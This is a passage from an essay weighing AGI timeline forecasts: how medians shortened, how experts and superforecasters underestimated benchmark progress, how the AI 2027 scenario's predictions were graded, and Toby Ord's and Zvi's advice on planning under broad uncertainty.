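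Long forecasts have also shortened a lot. In AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's implied median for AGI falls from about 2070 in 2018 to 2050 in early 2020 and 2030 by November 2020. Forethought cites a chart in which the average Metaculus forecast of the time until AGI fell from about 50 years to about five over a five-year period. The AI researchers in the AI Impacts surveys shortened their timelines by about 30% between 2022 and 2023.

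One prominent forecast underestimated how quickly algorithms would improve. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra estimated a median date of 2050 from the computing needed to train something like a human brain. In a retrospective quoted in a comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Scott Alexander says her forecasts of spending and chip prices were close, but she expected algorithms to improve by 30% a year when the real figure was about 200%. Over five years, that difference makes training about 65 times as efficient as she expected. She based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on a single image-recognition task, for which researchers had already found many of the easy improvements. Tom Davidson's model predicted AGI in 2040 when he built it, but with newer data it gives the late 2020s or early 2030s.

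Survey respondents have also underestimated AI progress on tests. In July 2025, AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students. Forecasting Research Institute (2025) reports that superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

In spring 2026, the Institute's experts predicted that the best model would have an 80% time horizon of 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, METR reported a model with a horizon of 3.1 hours. The experts also expected an eight-hour horizon by 2030, but at the recent pace of one doubling every four months, the horizon would reach eight hours in less than six months. In another 2026 report, on the future of AI research, the Institute said recent benchmark results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

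Forecasters don't always err in that direction. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyzes a survey whose respondents expected a top score of 88% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025. The actual score was 81%. The same respondents underestimated AI companies' revenue by about half.

An expert can also underestimate AI's progress on benchmarks and still be right about its effect on office work. These errors are a good reason not to put much trust in the Institute's 2050 date, but we can't use them to work out how many years to subtract. The experts have changed their minds only a little. Their average forecast of AI's impact by 2040 rose from 7.86 in the summer of 2025 to 8.06 nine months later, on a ten-point scale.

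### How *AI 2027* has been graded

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked specific predictions from their own scenario, *AI 2027*. They found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace. A preliminary analysis in July 2026 put the figure at about 75%. The table gives some of the predictions that the AI Futures Project checked.

| | *AI 2027* | What happened |
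|---|---|---|
| Best SWE-bench Verified score, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualized revenue, 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading AI company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading US company's advantage over rivals, late 2025 | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The overall grade depends on how the authors combine the results. Weighting each category equally gives 58–66%. Averaging all 15 predictions gives 75%, but seven of those are about computing power. By August the range was 70–90%, after the authors had dropped several predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark ones. The coding score in the table rose only about a fifth as much as the scenario predicted, so dropping that prediction probably raised the grade.

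People who expect fast change can argue that progress has run at about 65% of the pace predicted in *AI 2027*, a scenario many readers found absurd, and that this only delays the scenario. At that pace, takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, or from mid-2028 to mid-2030 if growth in computing power and staff slows as the authors expect. *AI 2027 Tracker*, a separate check from April 2026, rates 27 of 53 predictions as confirmed, ahead or on track, only four as behind, and the other 22 as still emerging or too early to test.

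A skeptic can reply that the scenario was too fast overall, and far too fast on how much AI speeds up AI research, which the rest of it depends on. In a reply to a critic on Second Thoughts, one of the scenario's authors explains that the score for AI research speedup is low mostly because they now think AI was helping less at the start than they had assumed. Naam adds that on OpenAI's real research tasks, the 80% time horizon grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than the scenario predicted.

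The 2025 grade is also a weak test of the main disagreement. The scenario's explosion comes in 2027, and someone who expected steady progress without one could have made many of the same predictions for 2025. METR's report is more relevant because it tries to measure the feedback loop directly. Lifland and colleagues calculate that, if METR is right, AI is now speeding up AI progress as much as the scenario predicted for five months later, though this measure had previously been far behind the scenario.

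The grade also doesn't measure how good the authors' own forecasts were. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median had already moved to 2028 by publication, and readers should treat the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario. If so, the authors should have expected that events would probably run slower than the story.

The scenario's political predictions did worse than its technical ones. It had China's government merging the country's AI projects by mid-2026, but in August the authors conceded that this had apparently not happened. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, sees the same pattern in Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, which correctly anticipated chatbots, written reasoning and AI agents but was mostly wrong about politics and culture. The newest forecasts also make a political assumption, that neither governments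 nor companies will slow AI down.

### What a median leaves out

Forecasters who give a median in the 2040s can still think AI might automate remote work in the early 2030s. Erdil, for example, gives a median of 2045 and a 30% chance within ten years. The other dates in the table are estimated by assuming that the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve, which makes long delays more likely than a symmetrical curve would. The experts' column uses their 25% and 50% dates and allows for the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive before 2100.

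| By spring of | Erdil: all remote work | Institute's experts: AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 15% | 2% |
| 2033 | 24% | 7% |
| 2035 | 30% | 11% |
| 2045 | 50% | 32% |
| 2065 | 70% | 56% |

Erdil's forecast implies about a one in four chance by 2033, more than three times the experts' chance, although the two medians are only five years apart. It also implies a 30% chance that the wait will last beyond 2065. These figures are rough, especially the experts', because a group's typical answers may not match what any one member believes.

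Toby Ord's median is 2038, with an 80% interval from three to 100 years away. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, he argues that everyone should have a distribution this broad, because informed people disagree too much for anyone to be confident in a narrow range, and many of them are very uncertain individually. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the total variation in forecasts came from uncertainty within each expert's forecasts and about half from disagreement between experts.

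His argument assumes that the people who disagree are about equally reliable. If one group keeps underestimating progress, its late dates should count for less. But the AI Futures authors have repeatedly changed their minds, which is a reason to be cautious about their dates too. Even their newest forecasts leave a 35–65% chance that AI won't be able to do all white-collar work before 2028.

Ord warns against picking whichever credible date is most convenient, and against waiting for the uncertainty to clear up, since by then it may be too late to do much. He recommends that governments prepare for AI to arrive early, when the world will be least ready. But he thinks long projects can still be worth starting. He gives transformative AI about a one in five chance of arriving within five years, so a book that takes five years to have an effect keeps about 80% of its expected value. By 2035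 the leading companies and governments could be different and China's chip industry much stronger, so he would put less effort into plans that depend on today's conditions.

Zvi expects much earlier dates but gives similar advice. He thinks a plan is bad if it needs more time than a 2027 timeline allows, or if it has no fallback in case nothing decisive happens that year.
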